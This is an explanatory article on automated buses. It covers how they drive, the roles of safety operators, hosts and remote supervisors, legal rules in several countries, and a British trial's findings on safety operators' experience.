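# Human supervision of automated buses: the safety operator's job, its removal, and how passengers come to trust the service

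## What an automated bus does and which people watch over it

An automated bus steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Several European cities run such buses on public routes, usually with a trained employee aboard who monitors the driving and can take the controls. Some operators have begun to take that employee off the bus and supervise from a control room instead. Under either arrangement, passengers have to decide how far they trust the service.

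Engineers and lawyers call the equipment that replaces the driver an automated driving system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving such equipment, defines it as hardware and software that together can do the whole job of driving for a sustained period under stated conditions. That job includes reactions within milliseconds, such as braking for a hazard, and choices that take seconds, such as picking a lane or judging a gap. It does not include setting the destination or the timetable, which people still do.

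### A trip on line 301

Line 301 in Tampere, Finland, connects the Lintuhytti residential area with a tram stop at Hervantajärvi. When the pilot began in November 2025, the bus had twelve seats, no standing room and a safety operator, a trained person on board who watches the automated driving system and can take over driving. Tampere University's *Schedule and Route Information* (2025) gives a journey time of about eight minutes and a top speed of 25 km/h. CIVITAS's *Tampere advances remote controlled autonomous mobility through metaCCAZE* gives the route length as 1.2 kilometres, so the average speed is about 9 km/h.

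Nysse, the local transport operator, says in its passenger guide *Robot bus* that the bus does not leave until everyone has paid and fastened a seat belt. Once the bus pulls out, the automated driving system has to work out where it is and what is around it. Public information for line 301 mentions only "sensors", but a larger bus in Munich gives an idea of what these might be. electrive's *MAN and MVG prepare pilot operation for autonomous electric bus* (2026) lists five lidars, six radars, eight cameras and a satellite positioning receiver. Lewis (2026) explains in *Driverless cars in London* that lidar uses laser light to build a three-dimensional map of the surroundings, while radar tracks other vehicles. Cameras detect what those two miss, such as the colour of a traffic light. Software combines this data to determine how to steer, brake and accelerate.

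A fixed route makes the driving task much easier. Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* explains that the route and stops of a Norwegian service never change, so engineers can map the surroundings in detail beforehand, which they cannot do for a private car that might go anywhere. The Stavanger bus carries a high-definition map and compares its position with it. Engineers can also drive through the same junction repeatedly before the service takes passengers. The bus relies on its sensors to detect anything the map cannot include, such as a van that parked at the kerb ten minutes ago.

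Braking force matters more on a bus than in a car because bus passengers often stand. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the European Commission generally limits acceleration in any horizontal direction to 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, though emergencies can justify more. A bus travelling at 25 km/h and braking steadily at 2.4 m/s² needs about 10 metres and three seconds to stop. Line 301 avoids the problem by seating and belting everyone. This makes sense because the bus may stop "very quickly" at an obstacle, as Tamminen (2026) writes in *Driverless robot bus*, the city's own announcement. Tamminen also advises other road users to keep their distance.

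### When the bus cannot simply carry on

If a parked van blocks the lane, the bus will stop, go round it by itself, or request the safety operator's authorisation to pass, according to Tampere University. In the last case, the operator judges whether it is safe to pass, but the automated driving system still does the steering.

The work can be divided the same way when people supervise the bus from a control room. Remote assistance means sending the bus advice or permission, while remote driving means steering and braking it. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, limits remote assistance to guidance without direct control. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said the vehicle therefore remains fully responsible for operating safely. He considered frequent calls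 for help a cost problem and saw the danger in a vehicle that needs help but doesn't call for it.

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. For line 301, that includes one short route at low speed. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to set the domain's boundaries and the system to recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, darkness and the state of the lane markings. If snow becomes heavier than the manufacturer allowed for, the system must bring the bus to a minimal risk condition, which is a safe state for a bus that cannot continue its trip, normally a stop.

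Under the regulation, the bus should signal to passengers and other traffic that it is stopping, for instance with hazard lights. It should stop in the safest place available, aiming to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s² unless something has failed badly. Braking at that rate from 25 km/h takes about 6 metres. The bus may set off again only after the system's own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone.

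*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 4 system drives the vehicle and brings it to safety without human help, but only inside its operational design domain. A Level 3 system also drives the vehicle, but a human has to be ready to take over when the system reaches its limits. The level can also depend on what a remote worker does. If that person has to drive the vehicle past an obstruction, the system counts as Level 3, SAE (2021) explained when it revised the levels. If the person only sends instructions and the vehicle gets past the obstruction by itself, the system counts as Level 4.

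SAE's levels describe the roles that designers intend for the machine and the human, regardless of what either does on a given trip. So a Level 4 bus can still have a safety operator in the driving seat, and the label alone is weak evidence that the bus could operate without one.

There is also disagreement about whether a bus that stops in a traffic lane has reached safety. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that it depends on why the vehicle stopped there. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is acceptable because no driver could do better. If the vehicle hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can manage, but the system has still failed, because a working one would have pulled over. Without some such standard, the argument goes, "Level 4" becomes meaningless,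 because any system that can stop at all would achieve whatever minimal risk condition it happened to be capable of. This seems right, and it matters in practice for buses, because readers learn very little from an operator's report that the bus "always reached a safe stop" unless they know where it stopped.

### Three positions, and many names for them

People watch over an automated bus in one of three roles. The first is the safety operator, already described for bus line 301. The second is the host, a staff member who is aboard to help passengers, not to drive. The third is the remote supervisor, who watches one or more buses from a control room and responds when they need help.

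| Position | Where the person sits | What the person can do to the bus | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator | Aboard, usually at the driving controls | Steer, brake and take over completely; approve a manoeuvre | At once, if already watching the road |
| Host | Aboard, with the passengers | Use the emergency stop, where there is one; no driving | As soon as the host notices trouble and reaches the button |
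| Remote supervisor | In a control room | Speak to passengers, approve a manoeuvre, request a stop, open the doors; steer only if the service has remote driving | After an alert or call, and after making sense of the camera pictures |

At 25 km/h, a bus travels 21 metres during a three-second delay. A safety operator with a foot near the brake may prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. A remote supervisor probably cannot, because they first have to work out what the cameras show, and is far more useful once the bus has stopped. When a safety operator takes control for safety, comfort or punctuality, the event is called a takeover.

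Sources use other names for these roles, sometimes loosely. "Safety driver" generally means the safety operator, while "attendant" and "steward" may mean either the safety operator or a host. In Cambridge, England, the Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Connector FAQs* call the safety operator a "bus pilot". CIVITAS describes Tampere as moving its "safety operators" from the bus to a control centre, where others would call them remote supervisors.

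The EU's term "on-board operator" is more misleading. This person may switch the system on or off, request a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while the bus is stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator may have the system move the bus to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive it. Yet *On-board operator*, an entry in the EU-funded Connected Automated Driving glossary, gives "safety operator" as a synonym. Someone comparing two trials by job title could easily treat an operator who has a brake pedal as equivalent to one who doesn't.

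Even official language can leave the person's role unclear. The British government's code of practice for trials asks for a driver or operator who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control, and Lewis notes that this person may be inside or outside the vehicle. The only way to establish the role behind a title is to find out what controls the person had, whether the rules of the service allowed the person to use them while the bus was moving, and whether the person's task was to watch the road.

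### Trust, and whether it fits

The terms for passengers' attitudes are also used loosely. In *Trust in automation*, a review that later work on automated driving draws on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude of expecting an agent, human or machine, to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a bus passenger, the agent may be the automated driving system or the company that runs it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A commuter who does not trust the automated bus may still ride it every morning because it is the only one that reaches the tram.

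Acceptance is willingness to use the service or to have it on the road. Somebody may accept an automated bus in their street and never want to board it. Perceived safety is narrower. It is a passenger's own estimate of how likely the ride is to end in a crash or an injury. Personal security is a separate concept, which means feeling safe from other people aboard. Line 301 runs until eleven at night on weekdays, and a passenger at that hour may trust the braking but worry about someone else on the bus. Answers to a survey question such as "would you feel safe?" don't distinguish between these two fears. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), an inquiry into driverless passenger services, treats safeguarding as a separate subject from road danger. Committee members had heard no convincing plans for passengers facing assault,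 coercion or a medical emergency.

People can trust automation too much as well as too little. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do "calibration". In their example of too much trust, the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the benefit.

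Both errors can also happen on a bus. After a hundred uneventful trips, a safety operator may monitor the bus less carefully because it has usually worked, which researchers call automation complacency. Another operator might brake for every parked car, and then nobody would learn whether the bus could have coped. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the same two risks for car drivers, who can keep control when the automation would have been safer or hand it over when it would not. Passengers can't take over the driving, and can do little more than stay off the bus, ask it to stop, or ignore the seat belt rule.

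Lee and See add two refinements that apply well to buses. Trust has good resolution when it changes with capability, so a passenger would trust the same bus to a different degree in sunshine and in heavy snow. Trust has functional specificity when it applies to particular functions. A regular passenger on line 301 might reasonably trust the bus to stop for a cyclist but still get to the stop early, because Nysse warns that the remote monitoring centre has a limited view of the area around stops and may not notice a latecomer.

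### The position in late 2026

Most automated bus services still carry staff. Munich's bus began carrying test passengers in November (Peters, 2026, *Autonome Busse*), and on a preview ride that month, Hertel (2026, *So war die erste Fahrt in Münchens autonomen Bus*) found a man at the wheel who now seldom touches it. The Cambridge buses also keep a person in the driving seat, because British law does not yet allow driverless vehicles on the road (Wolmar, 2026, *The useless bus*). Wolmar doubts that removing the driver would save money even if the law changed. A driver for a bus running 12 hours a day costs about £75,000, and Wolmar expects the extra equipment and the team overseeing the service to cost more. A few services have plans or approval to run without a safety operator. Tampere set 24 June 2026 as the date for line 301 to do so under remote monitoring. Norway's road authority has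 approved the same step on selected sections of the Stavanger route. For each deployment, it requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a service is safe enough under stated conditions.

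## Why operators keep a person aboard

A bus with a safety operator needs as many staff as an ordinary bus, so a transport company must have some reason other than saving labour to run one. Companies, regulators, unions and researchers give six reasons for keeping a person aboard: backup when the software fails, legal and insurance conditions, the duties a driver has besides driving, feedback to engineers, reassurance of passengers, and the protection of jobs. Better driving software would weaken only some of these reasons. The kind of staff needed also depends on the reason, since a host can put out a wheelchair ramp but cannot drive around a flood.

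### Backup for failures nobody foresaw

An automated driving system will eventually encounter a situation its developers did not plan for. Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022) base much of their case for trained operators on this in *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, a policy brief written at Carnegie Mellon University for American officials. They give the example of a New York driver who brought passengers safely through flooded streets in a bus full of water. They add that an experienced driver can predict hazards that are not yet visible. For instance, a driver pulling away from a crowded stop may expect somebody to run out from behind the bus.

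The best evidence Martelaro and colleagues cite is a hazard analysis by the US Federal Transit Administration, which found that a skilled bus operator offset many of the risks of automation, more so than an untrained car driver. But the analysis covered only Levels 0 to 2, at which a human is always responsible for the driving, so it is weak evidence about a Level 4 bus. In 2022 nobody had done the same analysis for Levels 3 to 5, and Martelaro and colleagues asked the agency to do it and to compare the hazards with and without a skilled operator.

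The brief's statement that most automated vehicles had been proven only in near-ideal conditions was fair in 2022 but is now dated. By October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee could report fully autonomous passenger services in several American and Chinese cities. However, the committee was mainly interested in taxis, and it is harder to improve on a bus driver's safety record than a motorist's. Martelaro and colleagues put deaths among bus occupants in the US at about 40 a year, against 23,000 in cars and other light vehicles, and buses also have a much lower death rate per mile travelled.

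Trial organisers can count the safety operator as a protection only if the override works. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, a British standard, therefore covers checks that a safety driver can intervene in emergencies as well as in planned takeovers. An override is useless if the operator has no time to use it. When a truck backed into an automated shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017, the attendant had pressed the emergency button but could not switch to manual control in time to move the shuttle out of the way.

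Better software should eventually remove this reason for keeping an operator, because a Level 4 bus is supposed to reach safety without human help. Martelaro explained in Streetsblog USA's *Will 'Autonomous' Buses Force Drivers Out of a Job* that automated systems tend to handle the easy situations and hand back the hardest. Until buses can handle those too, operators will get less practice as the software improves, but will still have to take over in dangerous situations.

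### What British law requires

Wolmar thinks the law does not yet allow a British bus to run with no one at the wheel, but the law firm Jones Day wrote in *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026) that Britain had opened its roads to commercial pilot schemes for driverless vehicles.

The official texts support Jones Day. Since spring 2026, a company has been able to apply to run a bus without a safety operator in England, Scotland or Wales. Wolmar is right to the extent that a company needs special approval to do this. Without it, an automated bus needs a person ready to take over.

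A safety operator need not be aboard during a trial. The Law Commission of England and Wales (2023) found no express legal requirement for a driver to be inside the vehicle, and the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) for trials accepts a safety operator outside it. The operator must monitor the road and the vehicle's systems, and be able to take control even if the system gives no warning. Organisers need no permit for the trial, but a passenger service must still comply with ordinary licensing. The department updated the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify its safety-driver requirements, according to the history of its page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

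The rules for running without a safety driver are in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which took effect as guidance on 31 March. A company has to get four things:

- approval and registration of the vehicle;
- a vehicle special order, which exempts it from rules it cannot meet, such as a 1986 regulation against leaving a vehicle unattended;
- a listing of the vehicle as self-driving under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018;
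- a permit for the passenger service.

To get the special order, the company must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The department also expects that most vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls will not get approval under current rules. The first British buses without a safety operator may therefore have an empty driver's seat.

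A company cannot meet these conditions by having the safety operator do the same job from a control room. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if no individual controls it, and no individual monitors it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The pilot scheme applies a similar test and limits remote assistance to advice, so a bus that needs someone to watch for pedestrians and brake does not qualify, but a bus with a host aboard can.

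The permits come from Part 5 of the same Act. That part came into force on 15 May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. The Department for Transport created the permits partly because the Law Commissions had warned that automated passenger services "may either be banned or entirely unregulated" under older law. That uncertainty probably explains some of the disagreement among commentators.

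A bus with a permit does not count as a public service vehicle, so ordinary bus law does not apply to it. Under sections 82 to 87 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authority granting the permit can attach its own obligations instead. It could presumably require a host on a particular route, although the Act does not require one on every route. Every permit holder must publish reports on how it meets the needs of older and disabled passengers and how it safeguards passengers generally. Permits can last up to five years, but the first will last around 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026).

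Liability depends on whether the service is a trial or a pilot. In a trial, the organisers are responsible for safety, and a failure to follow the code may count against them in court. In a pilot, the company needs insurance for third-party claims and for the insurer's own liability under the 2018 Act, which makes the insurer pay first when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An insurer can refuse to write such a policy unless a safety operator is aboard, even if Parliament allows the bus to run without one.

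The government plans to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into effect in the second half of 2027. An "authorised self-driving entity" will then be responsible for keeping the vehicle fit to drive itself, and a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody aboard is in charge. A company will then need evidence and a licence to run without a safety operator, and better software will help with both.

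### Norway, Germany, Japan and Texas

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to let vehicles drive without a driver in areas approved by the authorities, provided each vehicle has "technical supervision". By this the Act means a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre, usually from a distance. This person does not steer and need not watch continuously. The job does include some care of passengers, because the supervisor must contact the people inside immediately if the vehicle goes into a minimal risk condition.

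Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, with permission from the local public safety commission. The company must appoint a supervisor, aboard or remote, and someone who can go to the scene after a crash. In practice, however, Japan had so far tested Level 4 only on small vehicles or with a driver aboard, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026). The planned bus trials will use remote monitoring.

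Norway's 2017 act on testing self-driving vehicles leaves staffing to each permit, so the Stavanger approval could cover only some sections of the route. Texas decided in 2017 that a vehicle needs no licensed human operator while its automated driving system is engaged. In 2025, it added a state authorisation for commercial services without a driver.

| Place | Must someone be aboard? | May supervision be remote? | Who is liable? |
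|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, trial | No, but someone must be ready to take over | Yes | Organisers are responsible for safety; motor insurance is compulsory |
| Great Britain, approved pilot | No | Yes, for advice only | The insurer pays first if the bus was driving itself |
| Norway (2017 act) | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | The vehicle's insurer, regardless of fault |
| Germany (2021 amendment) | No, in an approved area | Yes, by the technical supervisor | The vehicle's keeper, regardless of fault, through insurance |
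| Japan (2023 amendment) | No, with permission | Yes, by an appointed supervisor | Usually whoever operates the vehicle, for injuries |
| Texas (2017 act) | No | Yes, though the act does not require it | The system's owner for traffic offences; ordinary law for damages |

None of these places requires a person aboard every automated bus. When a company in one of them says the law makes it carry a safety operator, the company usually has not yet applied for permission to run without one, or has applied but not received it.

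### Duties other than driving

Bus drivers do many tasks that no driving software handles. Streetsblog USA's list includes basic maintenance, supervising fares, giving directions, helping people with limited mobility on and off, and stepping in during violence or harassment.

American disability law requires bus operators to help passengers who need assistance, yet Martelaro and colleagues found in 2022 that the industry had no standards for ramps and wheelchair restraints that work without a driver's input. Improving the driving software, for example to detect cyclists better, would not help a wheelchair user board. Even simpler tasks need new equipment. Japan's bus trials depend on systems that open the doors and display the destination automatically.

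Under the British pilot scheme, the company must plan for these duties. It must explain how emergency services would get into the bus, stop it from moving and free trapped passengers, how people with limited mobility would get out, and how everybody would complete their journey. The Department for Transport accepts remote or in-person assistance, and its suggested safeguards include cameras and a panic button. Control room staff can calm passengers and call an ambulance, but they can't give physical help, such as releasing a wheelchair strap if the bus fills with smoke.

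This is the best long-term reason for having a member of staff on a busy bus, because better driving software would not remove it. It is a much weaker reason for having a safety operator, because a host could do all of this work, even while the bus is moving, when a safety operator should be watching the road. Martelaro told Streetsblog USA that it was unclear whether automation would give bus drivers more time for passengers or lead to larger crews, as on aircraft, where flight attendants assist the pilots.

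The need for help aboard also varies with the route. A short daytime line where everyone is seated and belted probably needs less than a crowded bus late at night.

Safety drivers and passenger assistants spend long periods with passengers, some of them vulnerable. In the British government's consultation, about 90% of those who answered the relevant question wanted both to undergo the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. Support for medical standards was 89% for safety drivers and 76% for assistants. The consultation received only 169 responses in total, about half from individuals, so these figures do not measure public opinion. The government is still looking for a way to vet staff who share the vehicle with passengers.

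### Feedback and reassurance

A person aboard can tell engineers why a trip went badly. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in a single-lane street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. The recorded data would include the camera footage, and a safety operator could add that most drivers would have gone past.

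Martelaro and colleagues want agencies to share a system in which bus operators can report such incidents, as well as incidents inside the bus. But the need for feedback justifies keeping an operator aboard only during development. Under the British pilot scheme, a vehicle without a safety driver records its own safety performance. The company must notify the government of a serious occurrence within 24 hours and report on it within 30 days. Regulators evidently think good records can provide most of the feedback an operator would.

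Reassurance may be a longer-lasting reason to keep a person aboard. In GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*, a union organiser argues that disabled passengers often rely on drivers for "assistance and reassurance only a human driver can provide". GMB represents private-hire drivers, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is reasonable. Martelaro and colleagues cite a review in which people expected automated vehicles to make the road safer but felt less safe aboard them. Better software may reassure passengers who fear a crash, but not those who fear another passenger's behaviour. A host would reassure the second group as well as a safety operator would.

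### Jobs, and the shortage of drivers

In 2022 the United States had 162,850 transit operators, and Martelaro and colleagues are concerned about how automation would affect them. They compare bus drivers with airline pilots, whose work has shifted from handling the aircraft to supervising it. Automation made flying safer, but only after airlines had taught pilots how it worked and how to work with it. Bus operators would likewise need more training, because the remaining work is mentally harder and their driving skills may decline. The researchers also want frontline workers and unions to take part in hazard analyses, since drivers know about dangers that an office safety team may miss.

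The brief acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a pilot may have minutes to deal with a problem while a bus driver has seconds. Even if a trained supervisor is essential in a cockpit, one on a bus may react too late at a pedestrian crossing.

Carnegie Mellon University's *New Research Offers Recommendations for Integrating Autonomous Driving Tech Into Public Transportation* says that trained transit operators are the best candidates for new jobs supervising and managing automated vehicles. This seems right, given what they know about roads and passengers. But an experienced driver could use the same knowledge in a control room, so this argument about whom to hire does not show that anyone must be aboard.

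Some unions want the law to require a person aboard. In 2023 the Teamsters, a large American union, backed California's Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a human safety operator in every automated vehicle of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, whether it carried goods or passengers. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. GMB London asks only for a "just transition" plan, with retraining and redeployment, and wants the authorities to start on it before services begin. A mandate like the one in the California bill would still require an operator however much the software improved. This appeals to a union that wants to protect jobs, but it is the mandate's main defect as a safety rule.

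Bus companies reply that they cannot fill the jobs they already have. The International Road Transport Union, an industry body, counted about 105,000 unfilled bus and coach driving jobs in Europe in 2023. If a route would otherwise close because nobody will drive it, automation might save the service without putting anyone out of work. This is a good argument for removing the safety operator, but it doesn't apply while the person aboard must have a bus driver's skills, because the company is still recruiting from the same short supply. Automation eases the shortage only when the company can use a host who need not drive, or a remote supervisor who can look after several buses.

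A shortage can also be a sign of poor pay. Median pay for US bus drivers is 36% of that for commercial pilots, according to Streetsblog USA. Martelaro expects supervision to raise the standing of the work, which might attract more people to it. Predictions about total employment are less certain. Wolmar doubts the British transport minister's prediction that driverless cars will create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade, since thousands of drivers would presumably lose theirs.

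### What the London Assembly asked for

In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee considered passenger safety, accessibility and jobs. Its inquiry was mainly about driverless taxis, but much of it applies to buses. The vehicles on trial were not accessible to wheelchair users, and the companies proposed to run them without a driver to help older or disabled passengers. The committee found no convincing plans for handling assaults or medical emergencies, and it heard of poor coordination between driverless vehicles and emergency services.

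The London Assembly Transport Committee asked Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to require clear plans for accessibility, passenger safety, data sharing and work with emergency services before consenting to any service. It also asked TfL to seek a fair transition and funding for private-hire drivers, who had told members they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. It did not ask for a driver in every vehicle. When TfL approved a one-year trial of up to 15 supervised taxis, the committee accepted a service with a licensed driver at the wheel, but said it would not yet expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation, because it had questions about safeguarding.

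The government cannot permit a bus-like service in Greater London without TfL's consent. But if TfL does not answer a written request within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, it counts as having consented. The committee wants the power to grant permits to move entirely to TfL, and Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, finds its case persuasive. The committee also wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

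In December the whole Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to research how the city might use autonomous vehicle technology in a model led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

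## Defining the safety operator's job, and choosing and training people for it

A company that keeps a safety operator aboard has to define the job, which usually includes most of an ordinary bus driver's work. In MultiCAV, a British project that ran an automated minibus near Didcot in 2023, the safety operator drove when the automated driving system was off, supervised it when it was on, and decided when to use it. The operator also had to keep the bus on time and help passengers who needed it. In *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) call the role a hybrid for this reason.

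### A shift from start to finish

Two other sources help to fill in the details of the job. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) advises companies on what people who supervise test vehicles should do before, during and after a trip. Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations*, describe a 13-week American pilot, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that took older and disabled people between their homes and a medical centre with one safety operator aboard. Taken together, the three give this sequence:

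1. Before departure, the operator checks the tyres, lights, batteries and sensors, which must be clean, unscratched and firmly mounted. A manager explains any software changes since the last shift, the system's known limits, the roadworks and the weather. At Didcot, operators also had to charge the bus and clean its cameras, which other staff normally do.
2. The operator engages the automated driving system and makes sure that it really has taken over. The Didcot bus accelerated quickly to 20 mph at this point, which frightened one of the operators.
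3. While the bus drives, the operator monitors the road and the system's display. Operators at Didcot also had to press icons on a tablet at crossings and junctions. Pressing them in the wrong order could make the bus brake harshly, until an operator explained the problem and the developer fixed it.
4. In a takeover, the operator uses the brake, accelerator or steering wheel to regain control. At Didcot it was mostly the brake.
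5. The operator then hands control back, which can be harder than taking it. The American shuttle had to be within three metres of its programmed route and pointing within 10 degrees of the right direction. If it had lost track of its position and the operator hadn't noticed, it could brake hard or turn sharply. It once swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off the seat.
6. At stops, and often between them, the operator helps passengers with ramps, wheelchairs, seat belts and questions.
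7. After the trip or shift, the operator reports unplanned takeovers, the traffic and weather, and anything new that the bus encountered. The Department for Transport recommends that the vehicle also record every intervention and its time automatically.

### Passengers and the road

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium gives the test driver one responsibility, operating the vehicle safely, and wants people in a moving vehicle to talk only about that. This is sensible advice for a test car with two engineers inside, but the only staff member on a public bus can't follow it, because passengers will ask questions such as whether the bus goes to the hospital.

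The operator can do the two jobs in turn at a stop, by keeping the bus stationary while a wheelchair user boards, but the jobs conflict between stops. In the American pilot, a passenger who was standing to look at the view and holding a support ring lost balance and suffered minor injuries when the shuttle made an emergency stop. An operator could have prevented this by turning round and asking the passenger to sit down, but would have had to stop watching the road.

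The shuttle's design made the job even harder. Zhong and colleagues report that operators sat on a backup seat without a backrest, that the screen showing sensor data was above their heads, and that the restart button was awkwardly placed. The operators found the work very stressful, partly because they had to keep deciding whether to override the system. But having an operator aboard was essential for older and disabled passengers.

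Contact with passengers may benefit safety by helping operators stay attentive. Flower and colleagues suggest that it did so at Didcot, along with frequent takeovers and regular changes of driver. This is plausible, but nobody measured the operators' attention, and a second member of staff was usually there to talk to passengers.

### Six bus drivers at Didcot

First Bus ran two MultiCAV services with the same electric minibus and the same six safety operators. Fusion Processing supplied the driving system. For five weeks in February and March 2023, the bus drove a 12-minute loop around Milton Park, a business park with a 20 mph limit. The park was busy at peak times, when a vehicle passed along its main road every 2.5 seconds in one direction. For seven weeks in June and July, the bus made a 10-kilometre round trip between the park and Didcot Parkway railway station. This trip took about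 40 minutes and included large roundabouts, traffic lights and a stretch at 40 mph. It attracted many more passengers than the loop.

First Bus advertised the job on a noticeboard at a depot west of London. It considered applicants' driving experience, their collisions over the previous five years and the number of complaints from the public. It also considered a positive attitude towards the trial to be key. The six people it chose had driven buses for between 4 and 16 years, with an average of 11.

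Training took less than two days. The drivers spent two or three hours on a former airfield, a morning in a classroom, and then four hours on the Milton Park route. The trainer, an engineer from Fusion Processing, put the airfield first because the drivers needed to know very little to try the bus, and the classroom material would mean more to them afterwards. The drivers liked this order too. In the classroom they learned where the sensors were, how to check the bus and switch modes, how to respond to hazards, and what the system would do at different junctions and crossings.

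If the six drivers shared the time on the road equally, each had 20 to 30 minutes on the airfield and 40 minutes on the route. There was no formal test, although the trainer would have excluded anyone who gave cause for concern. Drivers could qualify after two loops of the route in the driving seat, or about 24 minutes. Before the second service, the drivers spent a day learning the new route with the trainer, who told them where they had to drive manually.

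Two operators worked each shift, from 7:00 to 18:30 with two half-hour breaks, and took turns in the driving seat. The plan was to swap every two hours. They found the work intense at first and began swapping every hour, but went back to two-hour turns within four days. Most said they would accept longer turns, since they were used to driving ordinary buses for four hours at a time.

### What the operators told the researchers

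Flower and colleagues interviewed all six operators individually towards the end of each service, and interviewed the trainer. The operators had trusted the bus least at the beginning. Some worried that it would hit the kerb, or swing too wide on a left turn and meet oncoming traffic. One was so scared by its acceleration that he took control at every junction and roundabout. The trainer had told them to take over whenever in doubt, but he also encouraged them to relax and override the system less often during their first few loops.

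Their confidence grew within weeks. Three operators said that on the first service they took over two to four times per loop, not counting roadworks and places where they always had to drive. With four departures an hour, that is 8 to 16 times an hour. On the second service, one operator said that the bus could not cope by itself once or twice per trip, at most about three times an hour. These figures are rough recollections, and Fusion Processing was improving the software throughout, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the operators' experience.

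On the second service, many takeovers had little to do with safety. Operators had learned where the bus tended to brake harshly, such as near the entrance to an old power station, and took control beforehand to spare the passengers. They also drove manually at busy times because the bus was slow and other drivers tailgated it. When the bus was empty and traffic was light, they let it drive almost the whole route. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety because it goes up when the bus is full. Takeovers for comfort also make the harsh braking harder to study, since engineers get no new recordings of it where the operator always drives.

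The operators disagreed about what the system could do. Most reported problems with left turns on the first service, but one said that the bus was very smooth and had no issues. During that service the system could not tell red lights from green and stopped at both, so the operator had to override it when the light was green. Another operator nonetheless said that people make mistakes at red lights and the machine will not. The developers had also switched off the system's ability to pass stationary vehicles, so the bus stopped behind them, sometimes so close that the operator had to turn the steering wheel as far as it would go to get around them.

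They also disagreed about who was responsible in automated mode. Some thought the operator was entirely responsible, while others thought the system shared the responsibility. One put his own part in the driving at two out of ten and the system's at eight. In British trials, however, the Department for Transport makes the safety operator responsible for safe operation in both modes, and the trainer said the same about the operators' legal position. Flower and colleagues recommend that future training make this clearer.

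The operators learned a great deal after formal training, because Fusion Processing's engineers often rode the bus and answered their questions. One operator called this "a massive help". A company that cannot spare engineers could hold regular question sessions instead, as Flower and colleagues suggest.

### How far the Didcot evidence goes

According to Flower and colleagues, both services ran without any safety incidents or near misses, but one operator described the bus mounting a kerb at a roundabout during the second service. He did not take over immediately because the bus often went close to the kerb and usually corrected itself. Readers need to know what would count as an incident if this did not. His account also suggests that at least one operator had begun to trust the bus too much. Flower and colleagues acknowledge that trust could become excessive over time.

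The study had only six participants, all volunteers whom their employer had chosen partly for their enthusiasm. They wanted to stay in the project, and the interviewers' university belonged to the consortium that ran it. They still criticised the bus, so the interviews were not just publicity. But nobody measured how quickly the participants took control of the bus or where they were looking, and people are poor judges of their own attention. The trial is good evidence that experienced bus drivers can learn the controls quickly and enjoy the work, but much weaker evidence that they would react in time to a rare failure.

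This weakness affects one of the study's recommendations. Flower and colleagues say that stints longer than two hours may be possible on similar routes, because most operators would have liked them and none reported trouble concentrating. But they also suggest that the system's limitations may have helped operators stay alert by giving them plenty to do. Operators will have less to do as the software improves, and laboratory research suggests that attention to a monitoring task can fade after about fifteen minutes. I would not lengthen stints based on these interviews.

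### One person, two drivers, or a driver and a host

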